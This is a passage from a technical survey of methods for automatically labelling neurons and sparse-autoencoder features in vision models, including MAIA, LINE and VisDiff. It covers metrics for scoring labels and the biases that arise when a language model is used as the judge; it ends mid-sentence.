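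Bai and colleagues tested how much this selection helps by asking people to rate labels for 200 units of ResNet-50 from 1 to 5. The first candidate averaged 3.84 and the selected one 3.97. Selection made no difference in the earliest of the four layers tested, perhaps because the five candidates there were similar. In the second layer, it raised the average rating from 3.77 to 4.00 and changed one unit's label from "visual elements" to "colorful festive settings". These gains are modest given that selection requires generating 50 pictures per unit, and Bai and colleagues note that researchers can skip it to save computing time.

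#### What captions leave out

The captioner describes one image at a time, so it may omit a property that matters only because the other images share it. Suppose a unit responds to stripes and its exemplars show a zebra, a deckchair and a man in a striped shirt. The captions might be "a zebra in a field", "a chair on a beach" and "a man smiling". A language model could guess stripes from the zebra, but the other two captions suggest outdoor scenes or leisure. A vision-language model given all three images can at least compare them.

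How much caption detail matters depends on the unit. Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP's captions with the single best-fitting word from a list of 20,000. For the output units of ResNet-50, each of which stands for a class such as an animal or a tool, the labels' similarity to the true class names fell by less than 3% on every measure. But in intermediate layers, the researchers noticed that single words severely limited what the labels could express.

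Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, whose own method appears below, suspect that cropping images to point the captioner at the right region makes the labels worse. They think many crops are unrecognisable fragments, which lead to labels as broad as "various perched creatures".

Bai and colleagues labelled the units of a land-cover classifier, using a probing set that mixed satellite pictures with ImageNet and Broden. About 42% of the units in one late layer were labelled "fishing". Deleting all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class, and the researchers concluded that the units were irrelevant to the task.

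The units may have had zero activation on every image. All the images would then tie, and the program might return the same arbitrary pictures for each unit, such as those at the start of a data set. The first class in ImageNet is tench, a fish, and Hoang and colleagues labelled its output unit "people holding fish". Whether or not this happened here, a pipeline should discard such units before labelling, because the captioner will describe whatever pictures it gets.

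#### Comparing two sets of captions

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues introduced VisDiff, a method for finding what distinguishes one set of images from another, in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023). VisDiff captions both sets, has a language model propose differences from the captions, and then uses CLIP to rank the proposals by how well they separate the actual images. The researchers tested it on pairs of sets with known differences. For labelling a unit, the two sets would be the exemplars and the negatives.

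The ranking step checks the proposed labels against the images. If a captioner mistakes several ponies for dogs and the language model proposes "dogs", CLIP can rank that proposal lower. It can't add a difference that no caption led the language model to propose. Unlike the selection step in Describe-and-Dissect, the ranking doesn't measure the unit's response. A high rank therefore means that the label separates these two sets of pictures, but it doesn't show how the unit responds to new ones.

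Captions have the advantage that hundreds of them fit into one request, whereas a grid of hundreds of photographs would shrink each to a few pixels. VisDiff's approach therefore suits a unit with a large and varied set of activating images, as long as captions usually mention the property the images share.

### Repeated experiments

Both procedures so far propose a label from a fixed collection of images. In MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology object that labels made this way are mainly hypotheses, cover a limited set of inputs and are often imprecise. Their agent, MAIA, tests its hypotheses on the unit before it answers. It consists of GPT-4 with vision and a set of Python functions. The model writes short programs that call these functions, reads the results and decides what to try next. The functions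 let it:

- fetch the 15 ImageNet images that activate the unit most strongly, with everything outside the active region darkened
- generate pictures from a written prompt with Stable Diffusion
- edit a picture according to a written instruction
- read the unit's activation on any of these pictures
- ask a fresh instance of GPT-4 with vision to describe pictures, or to summarise what they share, without telling it the current hypotheses

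Suppose MAIA is labelling unit 212, the invented umbrella unit from the first section. It fetches the exemplars, sees people under umbrellas, and hypothesizes that the unit responds to umbrellas, rainy streets or ribbed canopies. To test these, it generates images of an umbrella in a photographer's studio, a wet street without umbrellas, and a parachute. The umbrella and the parachute activate the unit strongly, but the street doesn't. MAIA then replaces the umbrella in the studio picture with a straw hat, and the activation drops. After a similar test with a dome tent, it returns the label "ribbed canopies". The researcher in the first section needed 200 held-out photographs to notice that "open umbrellas" was too narrow.

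MAIA tested a unit that responded to bow ties by generating images of a bow tie on a pet and on a child, to see whether the wearer mattered. For another unit, it added an antelope's horns to an image of a horse. Its final answer can list several concepts joined by "or", so it can cover the different concepts that a polysemantic unit responds to.

#### Separating concepts that always occur together

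The MAIA paper shows the value of such tests on a classifier of four dog breeds. In the classifier's training pictures, each breed usually appeared against a particular background, such as snow or jungle. A unit's exemplars might therefore all show one breed in the snow, and looking at them could not establish whether the unit detects the breed or the snow. MAIA generated images of the breeds in different settings and measured the unit's response.

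MAIA examined 50 units this way and kept 22 that appeared to follow a single breed wherever the dog was. The researchers then trained a new final step for the classifier using only those 22 units. On test pictures with the backgrounds switched, accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 73.1% for the original classifier. Drawing 22 of the same 50 units at random gave 70.5%, and choosing 22 with a standard statistical method gave 75.7%. The statistical method reached 86.5%, better than MAIA, when the researchers supplied a small set of pictures in which breed and background were no longer linked, so an agent is most useful when nobody has such pictures.

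#### Which tools mattered

The developers tested which tools contributed by removing some of them and repeating the labelling on a quarter of the 100 units they had studied in each of three models. They generated pictures that matched each label and recorded the unit's average activation on them, so higher numbers mean better labels. Activations have a different scale in each model, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

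| Average activation on pictures matching the label | Exemplars only | Stable Diffusion pictures | DALL-E 3 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 4.64 |
| DINO | 1.48 | 1.98 | 1.88 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.34 | 3.62 | 4.34 |

On average, MAIA did worse with exemplars alone or generated pictures alone than with its full set of tools. A better image generator helped considerably in two of the three models, so the developers suggested that MAIA was limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. The small reversal for DINO could easily be chance, since there were only about 25 units per model.

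Experiments also seem to improve labels mainly in late layers. In ResNet-152, MAIA's labels scored 7.10 in the last group of layers and MILAN's scored 5.41. In the four earlier groups, their scores differed by at most 0.05. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experimenting, because MAIA also used a much stronger model to describe images. Still, if neither advantage helped in the earlier layers, there is little reason to use an agent there.

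#### How runs go wrong

MAIA's developers warn that it is prone to confirmation bias and draws conclusions from small samples. In one run, it generated an underwater picture that activated the unit more than any exemplar had. It then stopped and returned a description of that picture, without checking whether a more general label would fit. The prompt may encourage this, since it includes an instruction to revise hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments. A weak response to a picture that fits the label is just as informative, because it can show that the label is too broad.

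Using a fresh instance of GPT-4 with vision to describe the pictures partly guards against bias towards the current hypothesis. A model that has been testing the hypothesis "bow ties" for several rounds may report one in an ambiguous picture, while an instance that hasn't been given the hypothesis should be less likely to. But the fresh instance can only describe the pictures it receives, and MAIA still chooses which pictures to make.

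Faulty pictures cause errors too. The editing program had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and Stable Diffusion sometimes gave a property to the wrong object. If MAIA requests a picture without the bow tie and the bow tie stays, the activation will stay high, and MAIA may wrongly rule out bow ties as the cause. Its developers reduced such failures by having it request replacements rather than removals, such as a plain shirt in place of the bow tie. They conclude that a person still needs to supervise the runs.

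#### What an agent costs

An agent's cost depends on how many experiments it runs, because each round needs at least one more request to the vision-language model and often new pictures. Eight interpretability researchers who wrote their own programs with MAIA's tools took a median of seven interactions per unit, and up to 39 for difficult ones. At seven requests per neuron, an agent would send about 2.5 million requests to label the 352,256 neurons that Xu and colleagues studied. MAIA's developers also cite the price and rate limits of proprietary models, and they built the system so that open-source models can be used instead.

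### A loop without an agent

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) also uses repeated testing, but follows an experimental procedure set in advance. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that receives no images, and the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. It needs the unit's activations but no other access to the vision model.

1. The method measures the unit's response to 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five class names with the highest scores and five random ones form the starting list, and the method scores them again on generated pictures.
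2. The language model reads the listed concepts with their scores and proposes a new one of up to three words. It may not repeat an earlier proposal.
3. The image generator makes five pictures of the new concept, with varied angles and lighting. The unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the list.
4. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a summary of the three best concepts, which the method scores in the same way. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

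The language model has to infer a visual property from names alone. An example in its prompt gives "polka dots" as the answer when "soccer ball", "ladybug", "dice" and "dalmatian" all score highly. In a real run, the starting list for unit 1255 included "pool table" and "dumbbell". These led the language model towards exercise, and it eventually proposed "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. The closing summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so "weightlifting" became the label.

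On average, the language model supplied the final label for a quarter of the units. For the rest, none of its proposals scored higher than the ImageNet class names on the starting list. When the researchers allowed 20 rounds, scores rose quickly for the first five or six rounds, then steadily until about the fifteenth, and hardly at all after that.

#### How much better the labels are

The CoSy benchmark compares a unit's response to pictures generated from its label with its response to random photographs. LINE averaged 0.95 on it, CLIP-Dissect 0.84 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. But LINE chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit, which is close to what CoSy measures, and both used Stable Diffusion XL to generate the pictures. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other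 methods.

The researchers therefore added a test that uses real photographs instead of generated pictures. It correlates the unit's activation on each photograph with the photograph's similarity to the label. LINE's lead nearly disappears on this test, with an average correlation of 0.047 compared with 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect, both very low. A bug in the cropping code affected Describe-and-Dissect on two of the six models. On the other four, its average was 0.058 and LINE's was 0.056, so for those models ten rounds of refinement gave no overall advantage over captions followed by one round of selection.

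One likely reason is that average activation favours narrow labels. If a unit responds to all fruit but most strongly to strawberries, pictures of strawberries will activate it more than pictures of assorted fruit. "Strawberries" would then score higher than "fruit", although it misses most of what the unit responds to. In the terms of the first section, the score rewards precision but doesn't account for recall. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed something similar with unit 1255, where they thought "table-based exercise" captured the broader meaning despite its lower score.

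The loop may also follow one meaning of a polysemantic unit and never explore the others, although the full list of scored concepts sometimes reveals them. It missed a unit associated with graduation clothes, probably because nothing on the starting list suggested them. The loop also needs an image generator that can draw the concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues name as an obstacle for medical and satellite images.

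### Matching the procedure to the unit

The work per unit varies widely:

| Method | Requests to write the label | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues | 1 | None |
| Hoang and colleagues | 1 | 100, to test the label |
| Bai and colleagues | 1, plus a caption for each exemplar | 50, to choose among candidates |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues | 11 | Up to 105 |
| MAIA | Varies with the unit | Varies with the unit |

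In LINE, the image generator takes 88% of the computing time, so a smaller generator or fewer rounds would save more time than a faster language model.

A single request with exemplars and negatives is the sensible choice for units that respond to familiar objects or scenes, because current vision-language models can usually name these. Such units are common in late layers. Captions are worth considering when the labeller can't accept images, or when a unit has hundreds of varied activating images to summarise. They are a poor choice for units that respond to texture, position or viewpoint, which captions seldom mention.

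For early layers, one request with the active region outlined is probably as good as anything more elaborate. Neither the selection step in Describe-and-Dissect nor MAIA's experiments clearly improved labels in these layers, and an image generator can't easily draw an edge at a particular angle without also drawing an object.

Repeated experiments are most useful when the available photographs can't separate two explanations, as with the dogs and their backgrounds or the tench and the angler. They also suit units that seem to have several meanings, if the procedure can return more than one label. The main exception is specialised images, because the generator may never have learned what, for example, a rare tissue abnormality looks like. In that case, a weak response to the generated pictures isn't evidence for or against the label, and real held-out images are a better test.

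Few projects need the same procedure for every unit. A researcher can label each unit with a single request, score the labels on held-out images, and use the agent only for units that score badly or matter most to the research question.

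## Scoring a label by how well it predicts activations

Researchers test whether a label predicts a unit's activations by comparing those activations on a set of images with an estimate of how well the label fits each image. The images may be real or generated. The estimate may come from a person, a vision-language model or a smaller model that only compares images with text. Depending on these choices, the same label for the same unit can score 0.96 on one test and 0.18 on another.

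### Detection

A detection test scores a label using a judge's yes-or-no answers about held-out images. Meissen and colleagues adapted it from work on language models. They counted a sparse autoencoder feature as active on an image if its activation was above zero. For neurons, researchers usually set a higher cut-off, such as the top 5% of activations.

The score depends on three counts. True positives (TP) are active images that get a yes, false positives (FP) are inactive images that get a yes, and false negatives (FN) are active images that get a no. Then

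precision = TP / (TP + FP),

recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Some researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept, rather than the label as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the meanings of precision and recall. Comparing precision or recall between papers therefore requires knowing which convention each paper follows.

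#### What a balanced test hides

Suppose a unit activates on 500 of 50,000 photographs, all of them showing Dalmatians, and the labeller writes "dog". Dogs appear in 5,000 of the photographs. An error-free judge tests the label on 100 active photographs and 100 inactive ones chosen at random. The judge says the label fits all the active photographs and about nine of the inactive ones, because other dogs appear in 4,500 of the 49,500 inactive photographs, or about 9%. Precision is about 0.92, recall is 1 and F1 is about 0.96.

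The label scores much lower over the whole set. Only 500 of the 5,000 dogs activate the unit, so precision is 0.10 and F1 is 0.18. If the unit outputs 1 for a Dalmatian and 0 for everything else, the correlation between the label and the activation is 0.30.

The two results differ because the test has one inactive photograph for each active one, while the full set has 99. Balancing therefore makes false positives look rare. The test can also miss a less obvious error entirely. Suppose "spotted dog" is true of 1,000 photographs, including the 500 Dalmatians. The other 500 don't activate the unit, but they make up only 1% of the inactive photographs. A random sample of 100 inactive photographs will contain none of them about 36% of the time, and the label will then get a perfect score.

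Meissen and colleagues balanced their test sets to save money and to make an F1 of 0.5 correspond to random answers. Judging 50,000 images for each of 512 features would take 25.6 million answers, compared with about 100,000 for 200 images per feature. But on a balanced set, a useless label that is true of every image, such as "a photograph", still gets an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Precision and recall should therefore appear alongside F1. In the Microsoft experiments, GPT-4.1's labels for faces with random negatives averaged 70.8% precision and 67.5% recall, so their scores did not come from labels that fit every image.

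It is possible to correct for the balancing afterwards. If r is the recall, f is the share of inactive images that get a yes, and π is the share of all images that activate the unit, then

precision over the whole set = r π / (r π + f (1 − π)).

For "dog", r is 1, f is 0.09 and π is 0.01, which gives the correct value of 0.10. But the correction magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of inactive photographs as matching, even the perfect label "Dalmatian" gets a corrected precision of only 0.17.

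For a unit that rarely activates, measuring precision and recall on different samples is more practical. To estimate recall, the judge can check whether the label fits images that activate the unit. To estimate precision, the researcher collects images that fit the label and looks up their activations, which are already available once the probing set has gone through the model. Of 100 random dog photographs, about ten would activate the unit. The judge would have to go through around 1,000 photographs to find those 100 dogs. The researcher could instead use an image-text model to find likely ones, but it might retrieve only the most typical dogs.

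### Simulation

Yes-or-no answers ignore how strongly the unit responds. In a simulation test, the judge reads the label and predicts a number for each input. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²),

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The judge doesn't need to know the unit's scale, because the correlation stays the same if all the predictions are doubled. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for instance, Gemini Flash predicts the activations of language-model features on a scale from 0 to 10.

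In work on language models, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* found detection at least five times cheaper than simulation and about as well correlated with human scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) puts the standard cost for 100,000 features at about $3,600 for simulation and $588 for detection.

#### Predicting activations from captioned patches

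Simulation is harder with images, because the judge has to predict where in the picture the unit responds, which is why Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a segmentation program for this step. In September 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* presented a way to do it with text:

1. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of image patches rather than whole images, so each feature has activations for different parts of a picture.
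2. They divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid. LLaVA 1.5 describes the texture, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
3. For each feature, they pick the ten images with the highest average activation. The language model Gemma reads the captions for five of them, together with the activation of each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes the label.
4. Gemma then reads the captions for the other five images and for five random ones, and uses the label to predict the activation of every square.
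5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations of these 160 squares.

The researchers tested 27 autoencoders, combining three designs, three vision models and three image collections. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The captions carry useful information, since shuffling them reduced the score to about zero. A small user survey also supported the method.

A low score is hard to interpret, however. The captioner receives only a 56-by-56-pixel square of each 224-pixel-wide image, and that square may contain part of a wing or an unidentifiable brown surface. Many of Gemma's labels consisted of generic words. The score also depends on the model. For the same autoencoder, the smallest version of Gemma scored 0.20, a version with 12 billion parameters 0.35, and one with 26 billion 0.33. The same model wrote the labels and predicted the activations, so the comparison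 doesn't show which task the smallest version did poorly. The researchers acknowledge that the feature itself may not be the cause of a low score. They suggest that the latest vision-language models could do both tasks directly from the images, though they didn't test this.

#### Simulation with an image-text model

An image-text model such as SigLIP can replace the judge and needs much less computation. Bouanani and colleagues used this method to compare their labels. The similarity between the label and an image serves as the predicted activation. The model embeds the images only once, and testing another label takes one more text embedding and some arithmetic, so researchers can use all 50,000 images and don't have to balance the sample.

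*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used correlation to compare labelling methods on the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.19, Network Dissection 0.12 and MILAN 0.09. The paper's own method, which describes a unit as a weighted combination of several concepts, averaged 0.38. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so even the best method explained only about 14% of the variation in activations.

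Errors in the image-text model may account for part of the remaining 86%. For a unit that responds to grass near animals, the correct label could score badly if the model rates an empty lawn almost as highly as a field of sheep. Scores from this method are therefore better for comparing labels than for deciding whether a single label is good enough.

### Generating images from the label

A third kind of test generates images from the label and measures whether they activate the unit. No judge has to look at the images, and the concept doesn't need to be common in the probing set.

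MAIA's developers used this kind of test to compare labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts. For each label, GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images, giving 42 prompts per unit. Another instance of GPT-4 then picked the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it worst. The test compared the unit's average activation on images from these two groups of prompts.

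All three labels use the same 42 prompts, so a label's score depends on the other two. If all three miss what the unit responds to, none of the prompts will show it, and one of the wrong labels will still score highest. The developers say that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods.

#### CoSy

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that LINE's developers used, which can score a label on its own. The benchmark typically generates 50 images from the label. It then uses two scores to compare the unit's activations on these images with its activations on control photographs, which are usually the validation images from the vision model's training data set.

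CoSy's first score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the share of all pairings in which the generated image activates the unit more than the control image does, the same formula as Hoang and colleagues' score. CoSy's test is easier because its controls are random, whereas Hoang and colleagues use closely related counterexamples.

The second is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

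MAD = (mean of A₁ − mean of A₀) / standard deviation of A₀,

where A₁ and A₀ are the unit's activations on the generated and control images. A MAD of 4 means that the generated images activate the unit four standard deviations more than the average control photograph. AUC considers only the order of the activations, so a few extreme values hardly affect it, while MAD also shows how large the difference is.

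Kopf and colleagues first checked whether vision models respond to generated images as they do to real photographs. Generated images of a class activated its output unit slightly more than photographs did, but the responses largely overlapped. The researchers then scored correct and random labels for 50 output units in each of four classifiers. Correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. This is reassuring, but random names are easy to rule out. A score that separates "tabby cat" from "coffee mug" may not separate "tabby cat" from "cat".

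On hidden units in six models, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95, and MILAN's from 0.44 to 0.65. Some of MILAN's labels were phrases such as "white areas" and "nothing", which an image generator can't draw reliably. Kopf and colleagues argue that labels this abstract are also poor explanations for human readers. That is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" could accurately describe a simple unit. A low CoSy score is therefore weak evidence against a label that names a colour, an edge or a texture. This may also partly explain why all the methods scored worse in early layers.

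The two scores can also favour different methods. On ResNet-50, INVERT, which picks labels from a data set's own annotations, had a higher AUC than CLIP-Dissect (0.96 compared with 0.95) but a lower MAD (4.62 compared with 4.98). INVERT has an advantage on AUC because it chooses labels to maximise it, and the small difference in average AUC over 50 units could also be chance.

### Which scores can detect a wrong label

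Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that nearly all these tests have the same structure. Each compares a list of the unit's activations on a set of images with a list of estimates of whether the concept is present in each image. The tests can differ in where the estimates come from, how they compare the lists, which images they use, and whether they work with whole images or smaller regions. Network Dissection, for example, takes the estimates from human annotations of pixels and compares the lists by intersection over union. CoSy takes them from the prompts, counting the generated images as containing the concept and the control images as not containing it.

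This makes it possible to test the comparison, or metric, separately from everything else. Oikarinen and colleagues assume that a correct label should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad. They proposed two checks:

- **Missing labels:** start with the correct concept list and randomly delete half of the images marked as containing the concept. This imitates a label that is too narrow.
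- **Extra labels:** mark additional images at random until the number has doubled. This imitates a label that is too broad.

A metric passes if its score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both checks. The researchers ran both checks in eight settings with vision and language models, and on ideal units whose activations match a concept exactly. Passing is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a metric is good.

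The table below shows how often the score fell as it should in the tests on real units. It also shows the metrics for the invented Dalmatian unit, calculated on all 50,000 photographs. "Dalmatian" is the correct label, "dog" is too broad, and "Dalmatian puppy" is too narrow because it is true of only 100 of the 500 active photographs.

| Metric | "Dalmatian" | "Dog" | "Dalmatian puppy" | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
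|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC, predicting activity from the label | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, predicting the label from activity (CoSy) | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 59.8% | 99.3% |
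| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, five passed: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. F1 and intersection over union always rank labels in the same order, so a researcher needs only one of them. Cosine similarity is flawed because adding a constant to all the unit's activations changes it.

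Most of the failures occur because units rarely activate. In the Dalmatian example, a label that is true of no photograph has an accuracy of 0.99, because it is right about every inactive photograph. In the tests on ideal units that activated on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the check with extra labels. The problem is especially serious for sparse autoencoder features, because they are trained to activate rarely.

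The deletions and additions are random, but real mistakes follow a pattern, such as a labeller writing "dog" when the concept is "Dalmatian". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the check for overly broad labels using real categories that contain the concept, and got essentially the same results.

They also tested whether each metric scored correct labels higher than incorrect ones, using units with known functions. Pearson correlation did best overall. F1 did somewhat worse, probably because it needs a cut-off between active and inactive, and no single cut-off suits every unit.

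#### Why the choice of images matters as much as the metric

Because ratings of top exemplars measure only recall, "Dalmatian", "dog", "animal" and "photograph" would all receive full marks for the Dalmatian unit.

Adding a few random images doesn't solve the problem. Bills and colleagues calculated correlations on a mix of random passages and passages that strongly activated a neuron. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested correlation on this kind of sample, with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, the score fell in only 60% of cases with extra labels, and correlation failed the check. They believe this explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found low F1 scores for explanations that had scored very highly in the study by Bills and colleagues.

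The captioned-patch test also mixes top images with random ones, and uses only five of each. Five random photographs from the Dalmatian example would include no other breed of dog about 62% of the time. The inactive squares within the top images add some contrast, but they show grass, furniture or owners, and seldom other breeds. So the test can show whether a label identifies the right part of a picture, but is much less able to show whether the label is too broad.

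Tests on generated images have the opposite weakness, because they favour narrow labels, such as "strawberries" for a unit that responds to all fruit. A test that counts only the generated images as examples of the concept also wrongly counts any control images that contain the concept as non-examples. Leaving out some examples barely affects AUC and MAD, so they suit such incomplete lists, but for the same reason they can't penalise a label for being too narrow.

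Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining tests with different weaknesses, such as precision on generated images and recall on existing ones. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* uses three tests. One compares a feature's activations with masks from a segmentation program, another uses CLIP to measure the similarity between labels and images, and the last measures activations on generated images. The researchers use ImageNet's test images so that they don't score a label on the images used to produce it.

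### When the unit is at fault

If images that fit a label fail to activate the unit, the label may be too broad, or the unit may respond unreliably to the concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these explanations by testing features without a written label. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on new inputs similar to those that activate it. Sensitivity resembles precision as used here, except that the activating examples replace the label.

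For each language-model feature they studied, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activated it and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. In early trials, the prompt also included a machine-written description of the feature, but the new texts then activated the feature less often. The researchers attribute this to descriptions that were too general and imprecise.

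Most features did well. Of the 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of their labels, only 82 (6%) activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and only 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. These figures may be too favourable, because the researchers excluded features that activated rarely or didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples, which removed nearly four-fifths of the original sample. Across all the remaining features, the correlation between sensitivity and the label score was only 0.24.

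Poor imitations probably don't explain the failures. Human annotators rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because the autoencoder has a separate algebra feature. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew larger.

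The same thing could happen in a vision model. A dog feature might activate on every breed except Dalmatians because Dalmatians have their own feature. Any careful person who looked at the exemplars would still label it "dog". A researcher could test for this by having an image generator make variations of the exemplars without using the label. If the variations activate the feature but images made from the label don't, the label is more likely to be the problem. If neither set activates it, the feature probably responds to something narrower than what people see in the exemplars, although the generator may have changed a detail the feature depends on.

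### Why interpretability metrics disagree

Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by measures that involve no labels at all. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compared six of them with the captioned-patch simulation score across the 27 autoencoders:

- how accurately the autoencoder reconstructs the original embeddings
- what share of its features are active at a time
- how similar the features' directions are to one another, called coherence
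- how similar those directions are to real image embeddings, called the OOD score
- how similar the features' activations are to one another, called connectivity
- how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, called the monosemanticity score

None of these measures correlated strongly with the simulation score. The researchers counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.6 in either direction. The only three strong correlations were between the share of active features, coherence and the OOD score, and two of them went in the opposite direction from what the researchers expected. For instance, autoencoders with fewer active features had directions that were more alike, whereas in theory, sparse autoencoders should have few active features and clearly separate directions.

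The disagreement affects which autoencoder design looks best. Matching-pursuit autoencoders have the highest average simulation score in the published results (0.35) but the lowest average monosemanticity score (0.006). The plain design averages 0.26 on simulation and 0.040 on monosemanticity.

However, the result is weaker evidence against the individual measures than it may seem. Connectivity was at its maximum of 1 for 23 of the 27 autoencoders, which left too little variation to reveal a correlation. Monosemanticity scores were all below 0.11, whereas earlier work with autoencoders trained on whole images reported values from about 0.1 to 0.6, so the measure may not work well for autoencoders trained on patches. The comparison could also have missed a moderate correlation, because it used only 27 averages, many from the same images or vision model. And because each average covered a whole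 autoencoder, the comparison doesn't show whether the measures agree about individual features.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports better agreement. Its score measures the coherence of the sets of images that activate a feature, without labels or a separate embedding model. On autoencoders for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, the score was consistent with established measures of monosemanticity. This doesn't contradict the September study, since two measures of the same property should agree more often than measures of different properties.

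We should expect some disagreement even if every measure works perfectly. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that label-based scores show whether people can put a feature's concepts into words, not how many concepts it has. The unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes could score very well on a simulation test with the label "dog faces or cupcakes", but its monosemanticity score should be low because the two don't look much alike. Both scores would be right, since a high simulation score supports the label but doesn't show that the unit represents a single concept.

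Reconstruction, coherence and similar measures don't directly test whether a label is true, so a good result on them can't replace a test of the labels. Label scores from different studies are comparable only if the pipelines match. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of the variance in such scores for language models to choices in the pipeline. For example, a correlation of 0.35 from captioned patches can't be meaningfully compared with one of 0.38 from whole images, because they come from different images, judges and kinds of unit.

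## Biases of a model used as judge, and controls that expose them

A detection or simulation score depends on the judge as well as on the label. Random mistakes by the judge lower all labels' scores but leave their ranking roughly the same. Systematic mistakes do more harm because they favour particular labels, such as those that sound plausible or repeat the judge's own misreading of the images. Researchers have measured several of these biases on other material, including charts, written answers and the outputs of computer-vision programs. The biases may be larger or smaller for concept labels, but most of the controls need little change.

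### When one model writes and judges the labels

GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged the labels in the Microsoft experiments, and Gemma did both in the captioned-patch study, so a mistake that either model made in both roles could go unnoticed.

Suppose a unit responds to umbrellas and parachutes, and the model used as both labeller and judge mistakes parachutes for umbrellas. It labels the unit "open umbrellas", then marks held-out images of parachutes as matching that label. Those images do activate the unit, so the label scores well. A judge that could distinguish the two objects would reject the parachutes, and recall would fall.

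A correct label can also score badly when the labeller and the judge miss the same visual detail. Suppose a unit responds to herringbone cloth, but the model used for both roles can't detect the weave at the resolution it receives. It may write "jackets", which scores badly because most jackets are plain. If a person then suggests "herringbone", the model rejects that correct label too, because it still can't detect the pattern. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit has no nameable meaning.

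The obvious control is to repeat part of the judging with a model from another developer. Judging 200 images for each of 50 units takes 10,000 answers, about a tenth as many as the Microsoft team needed for one set of face labels. A person can then look at the images for which the two models' answers differ.

In another task, grading descriptions of scientific charts, agreement with human grades depended on which model was the judge. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's grades for 120 descriptions with those of human annotators, then repeated the grading with Mistral Large 3. The correlation with human grades was 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.80 for Mistral. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's grades were on average 15 points lower than the humans', and Mistral's were 9.8 points lower.

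In a separate test on 344 questions about charts, the two judges agreed on 87.2% of their verdicts and ranked the eight models they graded in the same order. Changing the judge therefore affected the absolute scores more than the ranking. A second judge matters more for claiming that a certain share of labels is correct than for finding out which of two methods is better.

Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right. *VisionQ*, a benchmark by Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), has 309 questions that ask which of two to four images is best on a named criterion, such as sharpness. The images are outputs of competing computer-vision methods, and the correct answer is the one that the source paper claimed was best. On 10 questions, all 21 judges missed that answer, and a median of 17 picked the same other image. If they had guessed independently among two or three wrong answers,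 the most popular one would have attracted only about 9 to 12 judges.

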